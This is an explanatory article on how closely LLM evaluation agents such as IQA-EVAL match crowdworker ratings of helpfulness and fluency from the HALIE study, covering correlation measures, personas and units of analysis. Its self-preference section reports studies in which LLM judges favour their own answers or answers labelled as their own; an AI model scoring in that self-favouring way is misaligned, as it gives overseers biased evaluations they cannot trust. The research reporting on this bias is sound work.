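# How closely LLM evaluation agents match human ratings of helpfulness and fluency in question-answering dialogues

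## Question-answering dialogues and how people rate them

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text that plausibly follows it. One of its most common uses is answering questions. People seldom get what they want from a single query, so they rephrase the question or ask about details until they have an answer or lose patience. This back-and-forth is called interactive question answering, and the model that supplies the replies is called the assistant.

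Developers can find out whether people find an assistant useful by paying some of them to try it and rate the experience. The raters are usually crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through an online marketplace. Each new assistant needs a new group of them. Having a second language model do the rating would be cheaper and faster, if its scores can replace those of crowdworkers.

A large language model (LLM) can evaluate question-answering dialogues in two ways. An LLM judge scores a finished dialogue, while an evaluation agent plays the user, asks the assistant its own questions, and then scores the conversation. In *IQA-EVAL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built such an agent and compared its scores with human ratings from an earlier study.

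The human ratings in this comparison come from the question-answering task in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), by Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, nearly all at Stanford University. The study's framework, HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), covers this and four other tasks, including crosswords and text summarization.

Lee and colleagues developed HALIE because, in their view, most tests of language models check the model's answers to questions but leave out the user. They suspected that a model's score on such a test would be a poor guide to how well people did with its help, and some of their results support this. On nutrition questions, the model that was least accurate alone tied for the best accuracy as an assistant. On US foreign policy questions, the model that did worst alone helped people more than the one that did best alone.

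### The quizzes

Lee and colleagues recruited 342 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to be in the United States and have more than 10,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 97 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these experienced workers may have had different incentives from people who use an assistant for their own purposes. A quiz took about 15 minutes and paid $5. At one quiz per worker, wages for evaluating four assistants come to $1,710, and the cost rises with each additional model or set of questions.

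The questions came from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large collection of multiple-choice questions for testing language models. The researchers chose five subjects: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and miscellaneous. They took six questions from each to make a pool of 30. Each quiz had ten questions picked at random from the pool, plus an attention check in the middle to catch workers who clicked without reading.

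One example question is what share of people thought Nixon should be removed from office before he resigned, with the options 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. Few people would know the answer offhand. To ask about it, a worker might copy out the question, ask whether 79% is right, or try something closer to a web search, such as "nixon approval rating after watergate".

Workers answered half of the questions with an assistant and half without one. The unassisted half was the experiment's control and also gave workers a baseline for judging how much the assistant had helped them. Workers were told not to use search engines, and a warning appeared if they switched browser tabs.

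When help was available, the worker could query the assistant as many times as they liked by typing into a box and clicking a button. The assistant received only the text of the latest query, without the quiz question, the four options or any earlier part of the exchange unless the worker typed them in. This was a dialogue in a slightly loose sense, because a follow-up like "are you sure?" would have reached the assistant without the answer it referred to.

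The model's answers therefore depended a lot on how workers phrased their questions, and the instructions included a short lesson on phrasing. In the example, the user wanted another name for the camelopard, which is a giraffe. When the user asked directly, the model gave a useless reply about a cross between a camel and a leopard. When the user typed the four answer options followed by the beginning of a sentence, the model completed the sentence with "giraffe". The instructions also let workers query the assistant however they wanted.

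Each worker had one of four assistants for the whole quiz. Three were versions of GPT-3, a model from the company OpenAI:

- TextDavinci (text-davinci-001), a large model with instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to do what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text.
- TextBabbage (text-babbage-001), a much smaller model, also with instruction tuning.
- Davinci (davinci), a large model without it.

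The fourth, Jumbo, was a large model from AI21 Labs that also lacked instruction tuning. This choice of models let the researchers look at the effects of size and instruction tuning separately, and instruction tuning mattered a good deal to users. Workers with Davinci or Jumbo found that questions often failed to get useful answers. One Davinci user switched from questions like "what causes cancer?" to typing "cancer is caused by..." for the model to finish. A TextBabbage user got vague replies when leaving out the answer options, and began to include them. Over the course of a quiz, workers with every assistant phrased fewer of their queries as questions.

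The exchanges were brief. Workers who had an assistant available queried it 86 percent of the time, so some questions had no exchange. The average number of queries per question ranged from 1.78 with TextDavinci to 2.66 with Davinci.

### The survey and the scores

Each worker filled in one survey at the end of the quiz. The later comparisons use the ratings from two of its questions. The fluency question was "How clear (or fluent) were the responses from the AI Assistant?" The helpfulness question began with "Independent of its fluency" and continued with "how helpful was having access to the AI Assistant compared to not having access?" Workers also rated how easy the assistant was to use, and explained in their own words why they had found it helpful or unhelpful and whether how they used it had changed.

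Both ratings use a Likert scale, on which the respondent picks one of a few ordered steps, here from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The steps may not be equal in size, since a worker may not see the same difference between 4 and 5 as between 2 and 3. Nearly everyone averages such ratings, which treats the steps as equal.

Workers completed one survey per quiz, so each helpfulness rating covers all of the assisted questions, about five per quiz. If the assistant was excellent on nutrition and hopeless on chemistry, the worker still had to give a single rating, and analysts can't tell from it what the worker thought of any one exchange.

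These are first-person ratings, given by the person who held the dialogue. Someone who only reads the transcript, as an LLM judge of somebody else's dialogue does, may rate it differently. HALIE's summarisation task gives an example. People who had to correct summaries written by the models rated TextDavinci the most helpful, at 4.20 against 3.40 for TextBabbage. Outside readers judged 89 percent of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the original article, but only 65 percent of TextDavinci's. The two groups were answering different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but they would still have picked different models.

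The averages for the question-answering task were as follows. Accuracy is the share of questions that workers got right when they used the assistant.

| Assistant | Helpfulness (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | Accuracy | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.60 | 4.35 | 69% | 1.78 |
| TextBabbage | 3.84 | 3.84 | 52% | 2.57 |
| Davinci | 3.52 | 3.22 | 48% | 2.66 |
| Jumbo | 3.26 | 3.17 | 54% | 2.32 |

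The first three rows matter most here because Li and colleagues used those three assistants and left out Jumbo. TextDavinci was rated highest on both qualities, followed by TextBabbage and then Davinci. The standard errors for these ratings, which indicate how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with other workers, are between 0.07 and 0.14. TextDavinci's lead is far too large to be explained by this variation, but the difference of 0.05 in fluency between Davinci and Jumbo could easily be due to it.

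Workers also rated generously. Davinci's users answered fewer than half of their questions correctly with its help but still rated its helpfulness above the middle of the scale. Jumbo's users were more accurate than Davinci's, and slightly more accurate than TextBabbage's, but gave the lowest helpfulness ratings. Helpfulness ratings measure how useful the assistant seemed, which may not match how much it improved the answers. This was even clearer in the crossword task, where people using TextDavinci on one puzzle were more likely to call their assistant helpful and less likely to fill in the right letters. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken confident, well-written errors for help.

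In a later post about the same data, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) describes people reacting differently to false statements. Some stopped using the assistant once they had caught it in an error, some ignored the errors and still described it as helpful, and others changed how they asked their questions. Two workers could therefore see the same fault in the same assistant and form different opinions of it, which matters when a model is expected to predict those opinions.

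Each worker used only one assistant, so nobody rated TextDavinci and Davinci side by side. A worker who gave Davinci a 4 had never tried the better model, and might have given Davinci a 3 after doing so. The averages in the table also come from separate groups of people. Lee and colleagues ran a regression to separate the effect of using an assistant from the effect of belonging to a particular group. They found significant differences in accuracy between the TextDavinci and Davinci groups, and they warn of possible confounding factors. Some of TextDavinci's advantage may therefore come from differences between the groups, since random assignment did not make them perfectly alike. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a full point in both ratings. Having everyone try all four assistants would have allowed direct comparison, but it would have taken each worker four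 times as long.

Stanford CRFM collected the data in the spring of 2022 and was already calling the models outdated by October 2023. OpenAI announced that text-davinci-001, text-babbage-001 and davinci would no longer be available from January 4, 2024. The dialogues and scores are public, so a new LLM judge can still score the old conversations. But the assistants are no longer available, so a new evaluation agent cannot hold fresh conversations with them, and new workers cannot rate them. Testing an agent from end to end on current assistants requires collecting human ratings again.

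Lee and colleagues foresaw that language models could be used as cheap substitutes for their workers and thought the idea worth pursuing. But they said researchers must run the evaluation with people at least once, to establish the ground truth and see which automatic measures correlate with it.

### What a correlation measures

Researchers usually judge an automatic score by its correlation with human ratings. They take a set of dialogues or other texts that people have already rated, have the model rate the same set, and calculate how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

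The commonest way to calculate it is the Pearson correlation, written *r*. If $x_i$ is the person's score for item $i$, $y_i$ is the model's score for the same item, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two lists, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two raters' deviations from their own averages for each item, then adds up the products. If both raters score an item above their average, or both below, the product is positive and raises *r*. If one scores it above and the other below, the product is negative and lowers *r*. The denominator rescales the total so that *r* always falls between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and -1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. A value of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, though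 there could still be a curved one.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a model each rate the helpfulness of five dialogues. The person's ratings average 4 and the model's average 3.

| Dialogue | Person | Model | Person minus 4 | Model minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 2 | -1 | -1 | 1 |

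The products add up to 2. The squared deviations add up to 4 for the person and 2 for the model. So *r* is 2 divided by the square root of 4 × 2, or about 0.71.

The correlation of 0.71, which most people would call strong, came from the model picking out the best and the worst dialogues. The model gave three of the five dialogues the same score, although the person had scored those three 5, 4 and 3. The square of *r* is 0.5, so a straight line fitted to the person's ratings would account for half of the variation in the model's.

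The model's ratings were also a full point lower on average, but this does not affect *r*, because the formula subtracts each rater's own average.

With so few items, a single score can change the result substantially. If the model had given dialogue E a 3 instead of a 2, *r* would have dropped to 0.56. If it had given every dialogue a 3, *r* would have been undefined, because the model's deviations would all be zero and the formula would divide by zero. The same problem could arise in practice with assistants so fluent that every one of their dialogues earns a 5.

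Two other coefficients common in this literature use the order of the scores instead of the distances between them. The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies the Pearson formula. The Kendall correlation compares the number of item pairs that the two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders, and it also runs from -1 to 1.

On the five invented dialogues, Spearman gives 0.71, the same as Pearson, and Kendall gives 0.67. The coefficients differ more when the relation is a curve. If the model's scores always rise when the person's do, but in uneven steps, Spearman and Kendall both equal 1 while Pearson is below 1. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) illustrates this (NLG stands for natural language generation, the production of text by machine). The survey also mentions a drawback of rank-based coefficients.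 When several systems are almost equally good, swapping two of them is a trivial mistake, but it lowers these coefficients severely.

Ties also cause problems. Older automatic measures produce long decimals that almost never coincide, but language models, much like people, tend to give whole numbers on a short scale, so many items tie. Kendall's correlation has a standard correction for ties, which the figure of 0.67 includes. Without it, the same five pairs of ratings give 0.5. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know which version a researcher used to interpret the number.

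The choice of coefficient is partly an empirical matter. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared Pearson, Spearman and Kendall on six collections of human-rated text, using 32 automatic evaluators, 18 of which were OpenAI models with various prompts and settings. They tested how well each coefficient distinguished better evaluators from worse ones. They also repeatedly split the data in half at random and checked whether the two halves gave similar rankings of the evaluators. Pearson did best on both tests, followed by Spearman and then Kendall.

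That is a reasonable argument for using Pearson, which Li and colleagues also report. Pearson gives steadier and sharper comparisons between evaluators, but a straight-line relation may not be what the user of the scores needs. Someone choosing between two assistants may only need to know which one people prefer, while someone reporting a helpfulness score of 4.6 needs that number to be accurate, and none of the three coefficients measures that.

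## How LLM evaluation agents work and the correlations reported for them

In IQA-EVAL, the evaluation agent talks with the assistant until the agent has an answer to a quiz question, then scores the conversation. Li and colleagues used written prompts for both stages, with no extra training, so they could compare different language models using the same procedure. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude.

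### From a quiz question to a score

Each stage has its own prompt, in three parts.

| Stage | Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conversation | Role | "You are mimicking a human." |
| 1. Conversation | Task | "You are trying to choose the correct answer for the given question." |
| 1. Conversation | Discussion instructions | Ask the assistant one sub-question per turn, include all the necessary information in it, and state the answer on knowing it |
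| 2. Scoring | Role and task | Act as "a helpful and precise evaluator" of the assistant's responses |
| 2. Scoring | Metric definitions | The meaning of helpfulness and fluency, each on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| 2. Scoring | Output instructions | Give each score on its own line |

A sub-question is any query the agent sends while working toward the answer. The agent starts with the first prompt, the quiz question and the answer options. It writes a sub-question, the assistant replies, and the agent then writes another or ends the conversation with a set phrase that begins "So, the answer is". The agent may also stop as soon as it can answer the quiz question, whether or not the assistant supplied the answer.

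As in HALIE, the assistant receives only the latest query, so the prompt requires the agent to include the original question and all the options in each sub-question. HALIE's workers were free to leave these out.

Li and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about bioelectrical impedance, a way of measuring body composition with a weak current. The question is why the current travels faster through muscle than through fat, and the options are that muscle contains less water than fat, contains more water, weighs more, or weighs less.

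In one version, the agent plays a user who already knows something about the subject. It asks whether muscle or fat has more water, learns that muscle does, and picks the second option. In the other version, it plays a user who wants clear explanations. It asks why current moves faster through muscle, and the assistant answers that tissues differ in resistance. That doesn't fully answer the question, so the agent asks why muscle conducts better. The assistant mentions water and electrolytes, and the agent again picks the second option. The agent's queries don't include the four options in either conversation, so either it does not always follow the instruction to include them or the illustration simplifies what it wrote.

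In the second stage, the model receives the question and the whole conversation, and returns its scores with a short explanation. It gives the shorter conversation 5 for both helpfulness and fluency because the assistant was concise and accurate. It gives the longer one 5 for fluency and 4 for helpfulness, commenting that the replies were correct but wordy and repetitive. A language model can score the same text differently each time, so Li and colleagues average the scores from several runs.

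The scoring prompt defines helpfulness in nearly the same words as the workers' survey. But workers can compare the assisted and unassisted halves of a quiz, while the agent has to estimate the benefit from the transcript. The agent also scores one conversation at a time, not a whole quiz.

### Two sets of correlations

Li and colleagues compared the agents' scores with HALIE's human ratings for TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci in two experiments. In the main experiment, the agents held their own conversations with the three assistants and scored those conversations. In the second, GPT-3.5 and Claude acted as LLM judges and scored the conversations that the workers had held. Li and colleagues don't report a correlation for GPT-4 in the second experiment.

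| Model | Simulated dialogues: helpfulness | Simulated dialogues: fluency | Simulated dialogues: overall | Human dialogues: helpfulness | Human dialogues: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.613 | – | – |
| Claude | 0.640 | 0.552 | 0.551 | 0.287 | 0.281 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.621 | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.306 | 0.424 |

All the figures are Pearson correlations. Li and colleagues call the results for simulated dialogues high and those for human dialogues moderate. The difference is clearer when the coefficients are squared. With GPT-3.5, a linear fit would account for about 39 percent of the variation in helpfulness scores on simulated dialogues and about 9 percent on human dialogues.

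GPT-4 had higher correlations than Claude, and Claude higher than GPT-3.5, on every measure for simulated dialogues. But the gaps are small, at most 0.031 for helpfulness, and Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these correlations, so the table is weak evidence that GPT-4 was really the best of the three. The overall correlation is also hard to interpret. For GPT-3.5 it is lower than the correlations for both helpfulness and fluency, so it isn't an average of the two. This could happen if the overall figure pools helpfulness and fluency scores, because an agent that is harsher than people on one quality and more generous on the other would then lose some correlation.

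The models' scores correlate less with human ratings on human dialogues than on simulated ones. For helpfulness, Claude's correlation falls from 0.640 to 0.287 and GPT-3.5's from 0.621 to 0.306. For fluency, Claude's correlation falls by about half and GPT-3.5's by less. This is surprising because a judge that reads the same conversation the worker rated would be expected to match the worker's scores more closely than an agent that held a different conversation with the same assistant.

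Li and colleagues say the drop occurs because models judge conversations between humans and assistants by different criteria from people. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain the drop. A model would presumably apply the same criteria to its own transcripts, so the correlation should be low in both experiments.

The explanation would also need some feature of human dialogues that brings out the difference, which may be the quality of the queries. A worker who types a vague question gets a vague answer, and the worker's and the judge's ratings may differ in how much they penalize the assistant for it. The agent's queries are probably more uniform, which would leave the assistant's ability as the main thing that varies. Li and colleagues did not test this. Alternatively, the two experiments may correlate different units, such as averages in one and single ratings in the other, in which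 case we could infer little about the models from the size of the drop.

The explanations that the models wrote for their scores slightly support the idea that they focused on different things than the workers did. GPT-3.5 was generally positive and often used words like "helpful" and "relevant", which the workers did not always use, but it noticed many of the same faults, including irrelevant and repetitive replies. Claude was stricter and focused on problems, especially Davinci's. In one case, the worker commented that the answers were there if one rephrased the questions well. GPT-3.5 found the same assistant helpful but not always accurate, and Claude called it vague, repetitive and not very helpful. Only the worker's comment treats the outcome as partly up to the user. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example that Li and colleagues selected.

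### Giving the agent a persona

The default prompt describes a generic human, while real users differ in what they know and what they want. Li and colleagues therefore wrote four personas, which they based on the survey answers of HALIE's workers:

- The Expert is knowledgeable, learns new concepts quickly and applies them when reasoning about the question.
- The Critical-Thinker wants the critical information and dislikes redundant detail.
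- The Adaptability-Seeker wants an assistant that understands imprecise questions.
- The Clarity-Seeker wants clear explanations.

A persona changes both the prompt for the conversation and the prompt for scoring it afterwards. For the Critical-Thinker, the first prompt describes a user who prefers "interactions rich in critical information" and tries to get such information from the assistant. The scoring prompt calls for straightforward, simple and concise answers, and Li and colleagues adjust the metric definitions to match.

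They did not assume that every worker was an Expert or a Clarity-Seeker. For each persona, they used the survey to divide the workers into those who fitted the description and everyone else. They then ran each interaction several times, giving the agent the persona in a matching share of the runs and the default prompt in the remainder, and averaged the results. If $p$ is the share of workers who fit persona $P$, the final score is on average

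$$s = p\,s_P + (1-p)\,s_0$$

where $s_P$ is the agent's score with the persona and $s_0$ its score without one. In a made-up case where 30 percent of workers were Experts, three runs out of ten would use the Expert prompt. The "Expert" result below is thus for a crowd that contains the right proportion of experts, and similarly for the other three.

All of these runs used GPT-3.5, the model with the lowest correlations in the main experiment.

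| Persona in the mix | Helpfulness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.621 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| Expert | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.670 |
| Critical-Thinker | 0.711 | 0.624 | 0.634 |
| Adaptability-Seeker | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.650 |
| Clarity-Seeker | 0.747 | 0.676 | 0.690 |

GPT-3.5 with any of the personas matched human ratings more closely than GPT-4 without one. The Expert persona gave the highest correlations for helpfulness and fluency, and its gain of 0.264 in fluency was the largest in the study. The average scores partly explain this. The default agent rated Davinci's fluency above TextBabbage's, whereas the workers rated it well below, and only the Expert mix ranked the two in the same order as the workers.

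The personas also changed how many queries the agent asked. With TextDavinci, the Expert mix asked 1.20 queries per question, against 1.57 for the default agent and 1.78 for the workers. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts needing only a few key explanations. With Davinci, however, the Expert mix asked slightly more than the default agent (2.20 against 2.00). Of the agent's versions, the Clarity-Seeker mix asked the most with all three assistants and so came nearest to the workers, at 1.64 queries for TextDavinci, 2.10 for TextBabbage and 2.34 for Davinci. The share of correct answers stayed the same or rose in every case.

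Li and colleagues conclude that personas significantly improve the correlation when they represent the crowd better. In their discussion, they state that the Critical-Thinker and Adaptability-Seeker personas rarely improved on the default, and suggest that few workers had those preferences. But their own table shows both personas raising all three correlations, by between 0.09 and 0.14. If four different descriptions of the user all help, including two that supposedly suit few users, some of the benefit may come from something the personas have in common rather than from how well they represent the crowd. Mixing scores from two different prompts could smooth out the quirks of either one, and any extra detail in the scoring prompt might also help the model make finer distinctions.

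Li and colleagues also tried reassigning the personas and report that the method is sensitive to incorrect assignments. This counts against the more sceptical reading, because incorrect assignments should do little harm if the gains came only from mixing prompts.

Because of this sensitivity, the developer of a new assistant would have to know how its users divide into personas before trusting the agent's scores, and the obvious way to find out is to survey them. Li and colleagues had this information because Lee and colleagues had already collected it from the same workers whose ratings served as the standard. Li and colleagues did not test the persona shares on a different group of people, so the improvement could be smaller for new users.

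### Self-preference

A model that scores assistants may have to score its own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines *self-preference* as a language model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by people or other models, and *self-recognition* as its ability to tell its own outputs from those of others. Neither term implies that the model has any concept of itself, and a model could in principle prefer its own texts without recognising them.

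Self-preference could distort a correlation in a way that general leniency could not, because giving extra points only to the agent's own model changes the pattern of the scores and possibly the assistants' ranking.

The risk was limited in the experiments above because none of the three assistants was also an agent, although OpenAI made all three assistants and two of the agents. In another part of the study, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 evaluate a group of newer assistants, including itself, on 1,000 difficult questions. They estimate that using human raters for this would cost $5,000. On one of the two sets of questions, GPT-3.5 rated Claude slightly higher than itself for both qualities. But no human ratings exist for these conversations, so nobody can check whether the scores it gave itself were too high.

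Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that they know of no verified remedy. The first of their two attempts to assess it was a debiasing prompt, which adds a few sentences asking the model to judge impartially and leave out its own preferences. When GPT-3.5 evaluated itself with this prompt, its helpfulness score went from 4.72 to 4.68 and its fluency score from 4.95 to 4.91. They also tried the prompt with GPT-4 on the three older assistants and describe the differences as slight.

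The debiasing prompt changed helpfulness scores only slightly. For fluency, GPT-4's score for TextDavinci fell from 4.77 to 4.40 while Davinci's rose from 3.03 to 3.53, which halved the gap between the best and worst assistants. Self-preference is an unlikely cause because GPT-4 was not one of the assistants, so the change probably shows how much the scores depend on the prompt's wording. A small change under a debiasing prompt could mean that the model had little bias to remove or that it can't remove its bias when asked, and this test can't show which.

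The second attempt was to average the scores of several evaluators. One model holds the conversation with the assistant as before, and then all of the agent models score it. Their average replaces the score given by the model that held the conversation.

| Model that held the conversation | Helpfulness: own score | Helpfulness: average | Fluency: own score | Fluency: average | Overall: own score | Overall: average |
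|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.613 | 0.624 |
| Claude | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.551 | 0.602 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.523 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.533 |

Every correlation rose, mostly by a few hundredths. Li and colleagues conclude from the two tests that self-preference has a limited impact on IQA-EVAL.

The averaging experiment is a poor test of that claim. The panel still includes the model that held the conversation, and averaging several imperfect raters tends to raise a correlation anyway because some of their errors cancel out. Comparing the model's own scores with those of outside models only would isolate self-preference. The experiment is more useful as evidence about panels. The same panel scored all three sets of conversations, so the differences between the rows in the averaged columns come from the conversations themselves,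 and those held by GPT-4 gave the closest match on helpfulness. Averaging also raised the correlation for GPT-3.5 much less than any persona did, which suggests that averaging alone does not account for the persona results.

Newer models have not outgrown the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told who had written them. To separate self-preference from real quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For model $j$ and question $q$, they calculated

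$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

$J$ is the number of judges and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 as the best. The first term is the average rank from the outside judges, and the second is the rank from the model's own judge. If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model's own judge ranks it third, $D$ is 2. Good answers do not by themselves raise this measure of bias, because the outside judges rank them highly too.

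Self-preference averaged 1.22 positions out of eight, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the effect. Ansari and colleagues also tested the models in conversations, a setup closer to IQA-EVAL. The eight models played doctors in 200 teaching cases, and a model from outside the group played the patient. Self-preference was smaller here, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation. They recommend panels of judges from different model families, which is stricter than the approach of Li and colleagues, who took two of their three evaluators from OpenAI.

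Researchers disagree about how much of this is a judge's preference for its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge often has to assess its own answer to a question it got wrong. Such questions are hard for the judge, so it may choose between answers almost at random and sometimes pick its own. To control for this, they replace the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measure how often the judge picks the replacement. They count as self-preference only the amount by which the judge picks its own answer more often than the replacement.

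The correction can be large. In a set of helpfulness comparisons, one small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6 percent of being better. Subtracting the probability it gave other models' inferior answers left only 4.9 percentage points. For a Gemma model, the figure fell from 43.5 percent to 22.9 points. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, half of the experiments lost their statistical significance. Their judges were mostly older and smaller than those in the medical study, and the two methods remove different confounds. Ansari and colleagues compared judges on a fixed answer, which cancels out the answer's quality. But a model that has learned a false statement may both write it and mark it as correct, and their measure would count this as self-preference even if the model did not favor its own text.

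Style seems to be part of the cause of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared list, so that judges could not identify a model by its prose. Without labels showing who had made each selection, the self-preference disappeared. With labels, judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the others, even if the label was false. Ansari and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction when they revealed who had written the medical answers, so the influence of labels may depend on the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where judges scored answers against written criteria, the bias was stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

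Self-preference doesn't appear in every setting. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared five models as raters of documents that people had written with an assistant's help. Using human ratings as the standard, it found no evidence that the models favoured documents their own assistant had helped write. A developer can still easily avoid most of the risk by choosing an agent from a different model family than the assistants under evaluation.

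### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of IQA-EVAL's helpfulness and fluency comparisons using models from 2025 or 2026. Having a current model score the old human dialogues would show whether the correlations of about 0.3 were low because GPT-3.5 and early Claude were weak, and it would require no new human ratings.

The study closest to a rerun of IQA-EVAL tests only the first stage, the simulated conversation. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations in which people used either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b to answer questions from MMLU, the source of HALIE's quiz questions. They then gave GPT-4o IQA-EVAL's conversation prompt and had it play the user on some of the same questions. For each question, they compared how often the simulated user and the real users reached the right answer.

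The correlation was 0.50 when the assistant was GPT-4o and 0.43 when it was Llama-3.1-8b. These correlations are for accuracy, so they can't confirm or refute the ones for ratings, but they give some idea of what the simulated conversation adds. Chang and colleagues also gave the assistant the full question and its options, with no simulated user. Its accuracy in that test correlated with the real users' accuracy at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8b. Adding the simulated user therefore made almost no difference to the prediction for GPT-4o and made it worse for Llama-3.1-8b.

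*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), which also uses a separate evaluation agent, reports a much higher correlation, with an *r* of 0.87 between the agent's scores and human scores on 50 dialogues. The human scores covered a single metric and came from one person, the study's author, who knew the scoring criteria thoroughly. The figure is not comparable with IQA-EVAL's because someone who applies the same written criteria as the agent should agree with it more than a crowdworker who gives a personal impression. The study describes the test as preliminary and calls for several independent annotators.

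## What the correlation is computed over

Each pair of scores in a correlation represents one unit of analysis, such as a dialogue, a worker, a question or an assistant. IQA-EVAL doesn't state which unit its correlations are computed over. The same ratings can give a correlation of about 0.4 with one unit and nearly 1 with another.

### Three averages

The correlation across assistants is the easiest to check, because Li and colleagues publish the average score each agent gave each assistant. The table compares the GPT-4 agent's average helpfulness scores with those from HALIE's workers.

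| Assistant | Workers | GPT-4 | Workers minus 3.99 | GPT-4 minus 2.69 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.60 | 3.67 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.601 |
| TextBabbage | 3.84 | 2.30 | -0.15 | -0.39 | 0.057 |
| Davinci | 3.52 | 2.10 | -0.47 | -0.59 | 0.275 |

The products add up to about 0.93. The squared deviations add up to 0.62 for the workers and 1.46 for GPT-4, so

$$r = \frac{0.93}{\sqrt{0.62 \times 1.46}} \approx 0.98$$

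Li and colleagues report 0.652 for the same agent and the same quality, so they must have used a smaller unit than the assistant.

The figure of 0.98 is weak evidence, even though it is much higher than 0.652, because it is computed over only three assistants. Any agent that ranks them in the same order as the workers gets a correlation of at least 0.73, wherever it places TextBabbage between the other two, and a random ordering has a one in six chance of matching the workers' order. Two unrelated sets of three normally distributed numbers would give a correlation at least as far from zero as the 0.98 figure about 11 percent of the time.

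Adding a few more systems doesn't help much. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models interpret excerpts from teacher interviews, one sentence per excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people rated a sample of 60. The Spearman correlation between Claude's and the people's average scores for the five models was 0.60. With only five models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation that strong 28 percent of the time.

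The same study shows how much the unit matters. The judge's coherence scores had a slightly higher correlation than its combined scores, at 0.67 across the five models. But the judge gave full marks for coherence to 59 of the 60 sampled interpretations, so those scores would be almost no help in deciding which of two interpretations was better.

### Four ways to group the scores

Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition among automatic measures of translation quality, whose organisers compare each measure's scores with human scores, either for whole translation systems or for segments, which are usually single sentences. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), WMT has more than once changed how it groups segment scores, and in 2022 it used three methods side by side.

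Gao and colleagues describe four groupings. Suppose that $N$ assistants each answer $M$ questions, and that $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ are the automatic and human scores for assistant $i$ on question $j$. With three assistants and 30 questions, the groupings are as follows.

| Grouping | Calculation | With 3 assistants and 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Put all the pairs into one correlation | One correlation over 90 pairs |
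| Input | Correlate across assistants for each question, then average | 30 correlations over 3 pairs each |
| Item | Correlate across questions for each assistant, then average | 3 correlations over 30 pairs each |
| System | Average each assistant's scores, then correlate | One correlation over 3 pairs |

The item and system groupings use the same scores but reverse the order of averaging and correlating. If $c$ is the coefficient, such as Pearson's, then

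$$C_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big((x_{ij})_{j=1}^{M},\,(z_{ij})_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

$$C_{\text{system}} = c\Big(\big(\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_{j} x_{ij}\big)_{i=1}^{N},\ \big(\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_{j} z_{ij}\big)_{i=1}^{N}\Big)$$

Papers use different names for the same correlation levels. *Ties Matter* uses "group-by-item" for what Gao and colleagues call the input level, and "group-by-system" for what they call the item level. A paper that reports an "item-level correlation" without a formula could mean either grouping.

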